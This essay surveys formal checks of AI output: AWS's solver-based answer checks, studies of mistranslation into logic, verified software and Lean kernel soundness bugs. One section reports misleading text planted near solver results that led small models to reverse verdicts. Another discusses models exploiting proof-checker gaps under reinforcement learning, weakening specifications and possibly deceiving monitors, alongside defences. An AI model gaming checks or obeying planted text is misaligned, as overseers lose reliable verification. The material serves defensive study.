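A pipeline that uses a solver to check prose translates three times. A person or a language model first turns the written rules into formulas. A language model then turns each answer into formulas that use the same variables. After the solver returns a verdict, a program or another language model puts it into words for the user. The solver works only on the formulas, so a mistake in any of these translations can cause a silent error even if the solver is sound.

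The leave policy requires a year of service and form HR-101. If the translated rules leave out the form, the solver will prove that an employee who never submitted it is eligible. If the rules are right but the translation of an answer wrongly records the form as submitted, the solver will accept that answer too. And if the solver correctly returns "satisfiable" but the model then writes a reply confirming the leave, the employee still gets a wrong answer. A mistake in the rules does the most damage, because it affects every answer about leave until someone corrects it.

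### How Amazon's product translates rules and answers

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes how AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, the product that compares chatbot answers with a company's rules, handle the first two translations.

The product splits the policy document into passages. For each passage, a language model writes variables and the rules that connect them, in the same kind of code as the dosing script. If the code is malformed, the product returns it to the model with the error message. The product then combines the rules into one set and merges variables whose descriptions have similar meanings. A solver checks the set for contradictions. Experts can read the rules as code or in stiff "if … then" English. The product generates this English from fixed templates so that no language model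 can distort it.

To check an answer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and claims. Translations can look different but mean the same thing, so the product compares them with a solver. For each reading, it counts how many of the three translations imply that its claim follows from its premises. A translation that contradicts the premises doesn't count, because a contradiction implies anything. If two models translate an answer as "the visitor cannot enter" and the third as "the visitor can enter", the first reading gets a confidence of 2/3 and the second 1/3. By default the product requires 3/3, so here it returns "translation ambiguous" with the two conflicting readings and a case that fits one but not the other.

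If the translations agree, the solver checks the claim against the rules. Bayless and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $50, or $37.50 in low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the resulting fee with credits, but doing so cuts the senior discount to 25%. Credits come in batches of five, and each costs 60 cents and is worth $1. Everyone pays 10% tax on what they spend. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in low season, and the chatbot answers no.

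Without credits the visit costs $35.75, so the chatbot seems right. With 15 credits, the fee is $38.13. The credits cost $9 and cover $15 of that fee. The senior pays the remaining $23.13 in cash, for a total of $35.34 with tax. The product returned "satisfiable" and gave both scenarios. Two language model judges, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, approved the chatbot's answer. Solvers work best on interacting conditions like these, as long as the translation is right.

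### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced the product without defining the figure in its title. The closest match in the paper by Bayless and colleagues is a score of 99.2% for what they call soundness:

1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers checked)

This meaning of "sound" is looser than the usual one, in which a sound checker never accepts a violation. It also differs greatly from ordinary accuracy, which was 42.7% in the same test.

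A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, repeats the test with newer models on 377 correct and 186 wrong answers to questions about policy documents. The researchers made most of the wrong answers by altering correct ones, for instance by removing a condition or turning a yes into a no. Nobody had reviewed the translated rules. The researchers checked each answer three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

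| Method | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations must agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% |
| AI judge, three votes must agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% |
| AI judge, one vote | 35 | 400 | 97.9% |
| LINC, a research system that uses a theorem prover | 1 | 75 | 99.9% |

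The product wrongly approved ten answers, which is 0.6% of all decisions and gives the 99.4% figure. But only 558 decisions concerned wrong answers, so the product approved 1.8% of the wrong answers, three times the 0.6% rate. Of the 179 answers it approved, about one in 18 was wrong.

The 99.4% score also depends on how many wrong answers the test contains. If only 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, a checker with the same miss rate would approve about two of them and score 99.8%. A checker that rejected everything would score 100%. LINC comes close to that, since it failed to produce usable logic for 696 of the 1,689 decisions.

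Amazon's checks approved only 14.9% of the correct answers (their recall). In 57% of all decisions, the checks failed to approve a correct answer. An and colleagues argue that this low recall is acceptable in regulated industries, because a model can revise an unapproved answer or a person can handle it. That is true when a wrong approval does far more harm than a delay. But the checks wouldn't suit a team that hoped to stop reviewing most answers, because about 85% of the correct ones would still need more work.

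The table also shows that the low miss rate comes from requiring several translations to agree. With one translation, the product did about as well as the AI judges, so a solver alone gave no clear advantage. Requiring three translations to agree cut the wrong approvals from 27 to 10, while requiring three judges to agree cut them only from 35 to 30. One likely reason is that judges can give the same verdict while reading the text differently, whereas the product compares the readings.

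Three models can agree because they share a misreading. Their agreement also isn't evidence that the rules are right, because the solver checks all their translations against the same rules. The paper doesn't separate wrong approvals caused by shared misreadings from those caused by wrong rules. Because the researchers checked each answer three times, the ten wrong approvals may involve as few as four different answers, which makes the 1.8% quite uncertain. An and colleagues also acknowledge that the altered answers may not resemble the mistakes language models make.

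The solver had a proof for each of the ten wrong approvals, but each proof was about a formula that didn't match the text or the policy. AWS's *Prove it part 2* says the product "never asserts something it cannot prove", which is fair only as a description of the solver.

Many pipelines let a model revise a rejected answer and try again, which gives a wrong answer several chances to get through. Bayless and colleagues tested this with up to ten rounds of revision. Their data included 14 questions that the source documents don't answer, so a checker should never approve an answer to them. A single AI judge approved answers to all 14, three AI judges that had to agree approved answers to nine, and Amazon's checks approved an answer to one. The sample is small, but the difference is large and is probably the paper's best evidence for using Amazon's product instead of an AI judge.

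### Contracts

Three independent studies from 2026 each looked at a different translation. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on 610 pairs of a clause and a claim, based on real non-disclosure agreements. The task was to decide whether the clause entails the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). The models translated each pair into logic and then into code for Z3, with up to three rounds to repair code that failed.

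Overall error rates ranged from 25.5% to 63.2%. The last column below adds up the cases in which the solver wrongly reported that the clause entails the claim, the mistake most likely to become a silent error.

| Model | Overall error rate | No usable code | Wrongly "entailed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.5% | 0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.7% | 6.1% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.7% | 15.6% | 12.9% |
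| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.7% | 23.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2% | 28.7% | 13.6% |

DeepSeek has the second-highest error rate but the fewest false "entailed" verdicts. Most of its errors were either code that didn't work or claims that were entailed but that the solver left open, and a pipeline would normally send both to a person. A team that chose a translator by overall error rate would reject DeepSeek even though it made the fewest dangerous mistakes.

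The figures are rough. The errors listed by type for Claude add up to only 12%, although all its code ran. Another set of results in the paper implies a figure of 57.9% for Llama. Stronger models would probably do better.

Part of the difficulty is in the contracts themselves. One clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. Many lawyers would infer that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, but strictly this follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. When the researchers relabelled existing data by this strict standard, 71 pairs changed from "entailed" to "neutral". Even with written instructions, two annotators gave the same label only 81% of the time. A translator therefore has to decide which unstated assumptions to add, and some of the models added ones with no basis in the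 text. When translating a clause about returning materials on request, one model invented permissions and obligations that outlast the contract.

The researchers also asked each model to work out the solver's result from the formulas without running the solver. Claude's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 83.0%, but its answers no longer came with proofs. All five models sometimes reported that a claim was entailed or contradicted when the real solver left it open, in 15.3% to 52.5% of cases depending on the model. Because a model can describe a formal check that never took place, a pipeline should run the solver and keep its output.

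### Solvers written by language models

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of translation. Three language models were given descriptions of 100 planning and puzzle problems, such as scheduling bus drivers, and wrote programs to solve 4,577 instances of them. In one version, the model wrote the whole search method in Python. In two others, it only described the variables and constraints, in Python or in MiniZinc, a language made for this purpose, and an existing solver did the search.

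When the models wrote the search themselves, 60.9% to 85.6% of the solutions they returned were correct. With the solver and Python, the range was 83.9% to 89.3%, and with MiniZinc it was 88.8% to 92.5%. But MiniZinc programs solved fewer instances overall because they often returned nothing in the time allowed.

Even with a solver, then, roughly one returned solution in ten was wrong. In the Python version, the solver returned 837 solutions that broke the problem's real constraints. The researchers examined 750 of these by hand, and every one came from a mistranslation:

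- In 38% of the cases, the model had left one or two constraints out of a long description.
- In 36%, it had connected its variables to the required output format incorrectly.
- In 16%, it had taken the problem for a better-known one. For example, it required a shopper who needs to visit only some markets to visit them all.
- In 10%, it had misread special values in the input, such as zeros.

All 750 came from 12 of the 100 problems, because one bad translation produces wrong solutions repeatedly. For the weakest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, asking for speed as well reduced the share of correct solutions with the solver and Python from 83.9% to 67.8%. Wang, Song and colleagues sensibly recommend letting the model describe the problem and leaving the search to the solver.

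These percentages can't be compared directly with Amazon's 99% or the legal error rates. Amazon's figure is based on wrong approvals as a share of all decisions, the legal rates include every wrong or missing verdict, and this study's percentages are the share of returned solutions that were wrong. The closest equivalent for Amazon's product is the 5.6% of its approvals that were wrong. Even that comparison is limited, because Amazon's product checks an existing answer while the task in this study is to find one, and the texts have little in common.

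### From the verdict back to prose

The last translation looks trivial, since a model only has to repeat a result. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) tested it on five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. They gave the models small logic formulas with a solver's verified verdict and asked them to report the verdict and state what it meant. Under neutral conditions, the models reversed the conclusion in only four of 240 trials, all with Llama-3.1-8B.

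The researchers then placed misleading text inside the formula or next to the result, as an attacker might do through a document that the pipeline retrieves. The models now gave the wrong conclusion in 61% of 480 trials, ranging from 28% to 91% across models. In more than half of these failures, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion, so a monitor that checked only the repeated verdict would have missed them. A warning in the model's instructions reduced the failure rate to 14%, but one attack written with the warning in mind raised it to 43%.

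These are success rates for deliberate attacks on fairly small models, so they don't predict how often an ordinary chatbot will misreport a verdict. Whatever the rate, the error is easy to prevent when the conclusion follows directly from the verdict, because an ordinary program can print the conclusion without giving a language model the chance to reverse it.

A chatbot that uses Amazon's checks mostly avoids this step, because they check the answer's own text and the application can send an approved answer unchanged. The risk returns if a model rewrites the answer after the check, so the application should check the final wording too. AWS warns that the checks don't protect against text planted to manipulate the model, and recommends separate filters for that.

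### Ways to catch mistranslations

Comparing translations from several models, as Amazon's product does, mainly catches text that the models interpret differently. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) instead checks a translation against concrete examples of what the text allows and forbids. It reports near-perfect precision on the cases that pass, which leaves the rest for a person to review.

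A checker can also abstain when it has no proof. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system that does this when it checks programs against specifications, and 92% of the verdicts it gave were right. An AI judge that ruled on all 206 programs was right on 72%. This gap is limited evidence about silent errors, because the judge accepted only two of the 103 incorrect programs. Its other 56 mistakes were rejections of correct programs.

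Test cases can show which translation is at fault. In Amazon's product, staff can write a test with a question, an answer and the verdict they expect. If the test fails, either the rules or the translation of the answer could be wrong. The solver can also generate a scenario directly from the rules, and the product then asks staff whether it could happen. No language model translates this scenario, so if staff disagree with it, the fault must be in the rules. For the leave policy, the solver might produce an employee with two years of service, no form and approved leave, and anyone in the personnel department would see the problem.

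This works only if the rules have a variable for the form, because otherwise no scenario will include it. AWS's product also generates a report that links each rule to sentences in the source document. The report is better for finding a missing requirement because a reviewer can look for sentences that have no rule.

Bayless and colleagues tried a full review on Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first refuses refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to board. The first translation turned both passages into strict rules. When a test answer said a passenger refused boarding could get a refund, the product returned "impossible" and listed the two conflicting rules, so the reviewers knew what to correct.

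Before the review, the checks approved two of the 18 wrong answers and 11 of the 44 correct ones. After several hours of review, they approved none of the wrong answers and 20 of the correct ones. With so few wrong answers in the test, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15%, and the reviewers had used some of the tests while revising the rules. The review also raised questions that only the airline could answer, such as what happens if someone dies on the day of travel. A full review is much harder for long documents. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

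Another approach is to have the user confirm the formal version of the requirement. Astrogator does this for Ansible, a programming language for setting up and managing computers. It states the user's request in a formal query language that resembles English, and once the user confirms the query, it checks AI-written code against it. On 21 programming tasks, it verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. Those figures measure only the code check, not how often a user would approve a subtly wrong query. Astrogator also relies on a store of facts about particular systems, which must also be correct.

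A language model's explanation of a formal rule is a poor substitute for such a language. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) asked models to explain 587 cloud access policies and then rebuild each policy from the explanation alone. For most of the reasoning models they tested, 86.4% to 93.7% of the rebuilt policies allowed the same requests as the originals, but for one model only 36.0% did. Yet that model's explanations of the original and rebuilt policies were very similar, so comparing the two texts would not have revealed the problem.

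Their tool, PolicySummarizer, starts from the formal policy instead. It calculates exactly which files or other resources the policy allows access to and writes them as a text pattern, which can be thousands of characters long. A language model then shortens the pattern. To check the short version, the tool counts the names that both patterns match and divides by the number that either matches. If the result is below a threshold the user chooses, the tool shows the long pattern.

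Vatsa and colleagues tested the tool with 41 software engineers and graduate students. In the hardest task, participants compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same access, and had to list any access that the change had removed. The share who correctly answered that there was none rose from 39.0% with only the policy code to 92.7% with the summaries. Everyone worked with the code first, so practice may explain part of the improvement, though the researchers calculate that practice is unlikely to explain most of it. The study covered only two scenarios.

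The summary lets a reviewer judge what a rule does without reading the formula. Across 546 AWS policies, the short patterns were on average 91% similar to the exact ones, but 27 had almost no overlap. Vatsa and colleagues recommend requiring a perfect match for high-assurance reviews, because even 99% similarity could hide the one folder that should have stayed private. Their tool counts only names up to a fixed length, 100 characters for AWS policies, so even a perfect match doesn't cover longer names.

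## What can still go wrong after a formal check says yes?

A pipeline can translate every rule and answer into logic correctly and still accept a wrong result. The proof may leave out a property or part of the system, its premises may contradict each other, its assumptions may be false in the real world, or the proof tool may have a bug.

### Code and properties outside the proof

One of the main theorems about lean-zip, the compression library that an AI converted to Lean, is that for any data under one gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer had a Claude agent attack the library in spring 2026. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, because Claude might have given up if it knew the code was verified. Sixteen fuzzers, which are programs that feed software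 random or altered inputs, then ran the library about 105 million times in roughly 19 hours.

They found no memory faults in the library's own code, but they did find two faults that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the part that reads archive files, which had no theorems. It used the size given in a file's header without checking it, so a tiny file whose header gave an enormous size could crash the program. The other was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. A size calculation could overflow, much as 7 + 1 did in the 4-bit example, and the runtime then reserved too little memory. This affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and a fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

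The Lean language probably explains the absence of memory faults as much as the theorems do, since the unproved archive code had none either. The theorem is also weaker than it looks, because two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The library does have further proofs about its compression method.

Sometimes the proofs cover a different version of a program from the one people run. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an AI system that verified two production cryptographic libraries. For one library, the proofs cover the portable version of the code but not the faster versions that use special processor instructions.

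The specification can also be wrong, and a proof that code meets its specification can't expose that error. In February 2026, CE Labs, which develops the cryptographic library libcrux, wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software (2026) replied that it had found three, two of them in the specification of the encryption method ML-KEM. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute.

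A team can look for gaps in a specification by deliberately breaking the code and running the check again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't cover whatever the team broke. The repaired rule for the invented drug gives 15 mg/kg up to a maximum of 1,000 mg, and the solver proved that no dose exceeds 15 mg/kg. That proof would still succeed if the team deleted the 1,000 mg maximum from the code.

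| Deliberate change to the rule | Solver's answer |
|---|---|
| Give 16 mg/kg instead of 15 | Violation found |
| Raise the maximum from 1,000 to 2,000 mg | No violation |
| Always give 0 mg | No violation |

With the second change, a 100 kg patient gets 1,500 mg, and with the third nobody gets any medicine. The property covers neither the overall maximum nor underdosing, so the team should probably add a limit for each. It shouldn't try to rule out every possible change, though, because the specification would then become a copy of the rule and repeat any mistake in it.

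### Premises that contradict each other

A claim follows from a set of premises if the claim is never false when the premises are all true. Premises that contradict each other are never all true, so every claim follows from them. Logicians call a proof from such premises vacuous.

Suppose the clinical team goes back to the faulty first version of the dosing rule, which gave a 50 kg patient too much. Someone restricts the check to adults by adding the premise that the patient weighs more than 30 kg. The check also still has a premise from a rule for newborns, that the patient weighs less than 5 kg.

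```
(declare-const w Real)
(define-fun dose () Real
  (ite (< w 50.0) (* 15.0 w) 1000.0))
(assert (> w 30.0))
(assert (< w 5.0))
(assert (> dose (* 15.0 w)))
(check-sat)
```

The solver returns "unsat", as it did for the repaired rule, although this rule still gives overdoses. It found no patient with an overdose because no patient weighs both more than 30 kg and less than 5 kg. If the team replaced the last assertion with its opposite, a dose of at most 15 mg/kg, the solver would return "unsat" again, which would "prove" that every patient gets an overdose.

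The standard test is to remove the line that describes the violation and run the solver on the premises alone. Here it still returns "unsat", so the premises contradict each other. If the premises are consistent, the solver returns "sat" and an example patient, which a clinician should also review. If the example patient weighs 4,000 kg, the premises are consistent but still need fixing. Amazon's checks include a version of this test and report a failure as "impossible".

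A single rule can be vacuous even when the premises are consistent. A hospital might require that every patient with the status "PAED" gets a child's dose, while its database uses the code "PED". The rule then holds for every patient because it applies to none. To catch this, the team can check each "if" condition in the specification by using the solver to look for a case that meets it. The team needs to limit the solver to codes the database uses, or it will return a made-up patient with the status "PAED".

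### Assumptions that fail in the real world

Cook looked into formally verified collision-avoidance software while working for Amazon's drone programme. The software was guaranteed to work if two objects flew at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude, among other conditions, but Cook remarks that aircraft that flew so perfectly wouldn't need it.

The vacuity test wouldn't have caught this, because two objects could in principle fly that way. Someone who knows how drones fly has to read the assumptions. The software could also measure the altitudes and raise an alarm when they differ, but the assumption is so unrealistic that the alarm would sound almost constantly. It would be better to prove a weaker statement that allows for gusts, turns and measurement errors, even if the proof is much harder.

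Software also depends on assumptions about other software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined Chapar, a verified system that stores data on several servers. Chapar's method assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates in a way that can lose or duplicate messages. A single lost message could keep one server's users from ever seeing an update, and a duplicated message could overwrite newer data with older data.

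### Bugs in the proof tools

The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks every step of a proof. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that Lean's developers extended the kernel for speed when they moved to Lean 4, and introduced some soundness bugs in the process. People found several more in the summer of 2026, often with the help of AI.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted even though it was invalid. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a complicated kind of data type. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour later. An ordinary mistake would have been very unlikely to trigger the bug, because Lean normally catches the bad definition before it reaches the kernel, and only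 a program that passed the definition straight to the kernel could avoid that check.

Surprisingly, the false proof had also passed nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language. Nanoda checks the part that the kernel skipped, but the version in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which its developer had already fixed. The false proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

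The Lean Language Reference's release notes for *Lean 4.32.1*, *Lean 4.32.2* and *Lean 4.33.1* (all 2026) describe at least six faults that could have led the kernel to accept a false statement. OpenAI's internal models helped find some of the August faults. In the table, lean4lean is another checker, written in Lean.

| Fault | Release with the fix | Would other checkers have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
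| Code running alongside the kernel could trick it | 22 July | Lean's recommended procedure for untrusted proofs was unaffected |
| Missing check on a data type (the Collatz bug) | 28 July | An up-to-date nanoda, yes; lean4lean, no |
| Stored results of earlier comparisons affected later ones | 21 August | Nanoda caught both known false proofs |
| Wrong test of whether an expression is a proposition | 21 August | Nanoda, no; lean4lean, probably |
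| Overflow in a counter used to manage memory | 21 August | Nanoda was unaffected |
| Bugs in old versions of an arithmetic library | 21 August | Yes, if they didn't use that library |

A second checker would have helped in most of these cases, but the choice of checker matters. Lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its developers had adapted that part from the official kernel. Nanoda's developer wrote it independently, and it still accepted the false proof in the fourth row. Checkers can share errors, as AI judges do, though these checkers did so less often. According to The Lean Language Reference, Lean now comes with five kernels, two of which have been proved correct.

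The stakes can be high because people can no longer read some of the proofs these programs check. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that kernels in several programming languages allow cross-checking, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

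Extra kernels don't help with every fault. To save time, a Lean proof can run compiled code and trust the result, which is called native evaluation. The security firm Trail of Bits found that one of Lean's text functions could give one result by its logical definition and another when compiled. A proof using native evaluation could therefore establish a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses this to "prove" the theorem. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety part of the problem within about three hours of the report and the mismatch within five days.

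The independent checkers can't check proofs that use native evaluation because they don't have Lean's compiler. An axiom audit reveals these proofs, using one command that lists every axiom a proof relies on. The list should normally contain just three standard axioms, and native evaluation or an unfinished proof adds another. The audit takes seconds, so there is little reason to skip it.

Most checks of AI output use SMT solvers, not proof assistants, and solvers have bugs too. *Testing Program Analyzers and Verifiers* (Christakis, Donaldson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a seminar where researchers compared such findings. One testing tool had found 25 new bugs in the solvers Z3, cvc5 and dReal, including logical errors that had been in released versions for years. Another had found seven cases in which commercial tools wrongly reported that a chip design was equivalent to its specification.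 TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check that a team found in cvc5 while testing its own verifier. The program that calls the solver can also have bugs. The clinical verifier, for example, briefly counted timeouts as proofs. Running a second solver, or having a separate program check the first one's proof, protects against many solver bugs but not against a mistake in the formulas that both receive.

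It is unclear how much these bugs matter in practice. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, isn't fully convinced that they pose a real danger, despite having helped to find many of them. Cook gives a good reason for doubt. An AI's wrong proof would have to be wrong in just the way that exploits an unknown bug, which is very unlikely to happen by accident.

### Where the errors usually are

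The best count of bugs in verified systems comes from Fonseca and colleagues, who spent more than eight months examining Chapar, IronFleet and Verdi and found 16.

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and users | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| The proved protocols | 0 |

The proofs were effective against protocol bugs, which are common in mature systems without proofs. Most of the problems were in a few hundred lines of connecting code. For instance, Verdi's server relied on each user request arriving in one piece, and it crashed when one didn't.

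In 2011, Csmith, a program that generates random C code to test compilers, found bugs in the unproved front end of the verified compiler CompCert but none in its proved optimisation steps. CompCert's main developer then extended the proofs to cover more of the front end. The two faults in lean-zip were also outside the proved code.

These results suggest that the most common problem is unproved code next to the proved part. The evidence is limited, because Fonseca and colleagues studied three research prototypes and didn't look for bugs in the underlying solvers, proof assistants or operating systems. Missing requirements are also harder to count than crashes, because someone first has to notice that a requirement is missing. In a pipeline that checks prose, mistranslation may well cause more errors than all of these problems.

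Testing works well on the connecting code. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that covers only the unproved parts, mainly where they meet the proved code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. A team can do the same for an AI pipeline by testing how it reads patient records, converts units and handles a solver's timeout. But these tests have the same statistical limits as any others. If the code that reads the patient's weight gets one record in 10,000 wrong, the pipeline's doses are no more reliable than that, even if the dosing rule has been proved correct.

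### When a model learns to pass the check

Cook's argument about tool bugs assumes that errors are accidental, so it is much weaker when an AI system tries many times to get an output past the checker.

Suppose a checker accepts one wrong output in a million. A pipeline with 10,000 wrong outputs a year would then have a silent error about once a century. Now suppose that a model is trying to prove a false statement and submits a new attempt after each rejection. If m is the miss rate and each attempt is an independent guess, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

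1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If a model tries to prove a false statement, any proof that the checker accepts must exploit a fault. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance that the checker accepts at least one false proof is about 63% after a million attempts and over 99% after five million. A model that learns from each rejection would probably need far fewer attempts.

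In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior was rewarded. If the reward comes from a proof checker and the model happens to use a gap in the check, training makes it more likely to do so again. A fault that almost never mattered can then occur regularly, and the miss rate the team measured before training no longer applies.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas. Max bets that by about September 2027, a flawed AI-written Lean proof will pass the recommended checks and take experts at least 48 hours to expose. He argues that labs have strong reasons to train models on Lean and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. Both worry that a model trained to defeat a proof checker and its monitors could also be good at deceiving people.

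Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will catch the false proofs quickly. Lean lets them inspect a proof in many ways, and a trick that survives one inspection tends to fail another. For example, Lean immediately rejects the bad definition from the Collatz "disproof" if someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code.

Thomas may well win the bet, but his argument depends on experts taking an interest in the proof. They are likely to do so for a famous conjecture, but unlikely to for one of tens of thousands of insurance claims. A pipeline that automatically acts on accepted outputs has to catch a false proof before anyone has looked at it.

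The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as malicious ones and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. A trusted person first writes the statement to be proved in a separate file, and the AI supplies only the proof. Comparator then confirms that the AI hasn't altered the statement or any definition it depends on, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that every selected kernel accepts it. It builds the proof in an isolated environment so that the AI's code can't tamper with the check. Comparator wouldn't have stopped the Collatz "disproof" in July, since both kernels had bugs, but it rules out many simpler tricks.

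*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* follows a similar principle, using mechanical checks instead of prompt instructions wherever possible to block routes to a false success. This makes sense for any pipeline in which a model revises its work until it passes. Weakening the specification may be the easiest way to pass, so the model shouldn't have permission to edit it.

A team can also keep a different checker in reserve. The model gets unlimited feedback from the first checker, while the reserve checker examines only the final version and the model never sees its results. The model then can't adapt to the reserve checker by trial and error, but it may still exploit that checker's published bugs, so the team has to keep the checker up to date.

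## What does a formal check cost to build, run and maintain?

The solver script for the invented drug has seven lines and runs almost instantly, but a hospital that relied on it would have other costs, some of which would continue after the check was running.

| Cost | When the team pays it | In the dosing example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | At the start and whenever the policy changes | Clinicians agree on the limit and its exceptions |
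| Modelling | At the start and whenever the system changes | An engineer describes the units, weights and pump rounding |
| Proof | Once for each version of the rule or program | Almost nothing, because the solver finds it |
| Computing | At every check | A fraction of a cent |
| False rejections | Whenever the checker rejects a correct output | A pharmacist reviews a correct dose while the patient waits |
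| Repair | Whenever the rules, code or tools change | Someone updates the formula and runs the check again |

False rejections are easy to overlook because they don't appear on an invoice. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of a million outputs a year and each rejection takes up $5 of somebody's time, the false rejections cost $100,000 a year.

For verified software, proof used to be by far the largest cost, and it is the one that AI has reduced most.

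### What proofs cost before AI

The best-known figures come from the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the design, code, documentation and proof took about 25 person-years in total. The proof took about 20 of these, including roughly nine spent on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, gives a narrower estimate of 12 person-years and $350 per line of code, or about $3 million in total.

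Donaldson cites about 165,000 lines of proof for seL4's 8,700 lines of C, or 19 to 1. CompCert needed 32,000 lines of proof for a compiler of about 6,000 lines, roughly 5 to 1, and took about three person-years. CompCert's ratio is probably lower partly because its developers wrote most of the compiler in the proof assistant's own language, while the seL4 team had to reason about C and its pointers.

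*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* also reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Doubling the specification would then quadruple the effort, while splitting it into two independent halves would halve the total. A team that needs to prove only one property of one small module should therefore need far less effort than seL4 took.

Changes also took a lot of work. When the seL4 team added a new way for programs to reply to each other, it changed less than 5% of the code but needed about a person-year to repair the proof. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report that the team still kept the proof current through almost a decade of changes.

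### What AI agents have changed

Two MIT researchers verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used for teaching, with Claude agents writing the proofs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports that this took 102 days and less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus the cost of rented servers. That is less than one person-year, even if both researchers worked on nothing else. The proof starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. The work also uncovered ten bugs in the kernel. The proof doesn't show that the system will always keep making progress, or that one process can't read another's data.

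The proof development has about 1.6 million lines, a fifth of them generated by scripts, for 6,657 lines of kernel code. That is about 240 lines of proof per line of kernel code, although the proof also covers hardware and several user programs. A ratio like this would once have meant decades of work, but nobody reads these proofs, so their length mostly adds computing time. Checking everything takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine.

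The slowest part was changing specifications. When the researchers tried to prove what the system prints after a user types a command, they kept finding that their specifications of the kernel's functions were too weak, and each revision took about an hour. When a goal was vague, agents sometimes worked for days without converging. Late in the project, the researchers learned that their theorem about surviving a crash was vacuous because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full.

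Smaller programs need less supervision. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) had agents verify 35 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on the Ethereum blockchain. The agents proved that each contract's compiled code behaves as a more readable specification describes. For the nine contracts with detailed records, the specification took one to five hours and the proof took six to 35. Four of the nine proofs needed no human input after the first prompt. The specifications were quick to write partly because a script drafted most of them from the contracts' source code. They therefore describe what a contract does, which may not be what its owners want.

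### One expert and five agents

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) claims that verification is no longer an overhead, because it lets one person safely direct AI agents that work too fast for anyone to review.

Over five weeks in July and August 2026, Hickey directed five long-running Claude agents on consumer subscriptions. The agents spent most of that time on mathematics and wrote over 320,000 lines of Lean, including proofs of well-known theorems about prime numbers. In the last seven days they built a compiler with about 5,000 lines of Lean, a program that switches between tasks, and a processor design that Hickey submitted for manufacture. Lean checked the proofs, so nobody reviewed them.

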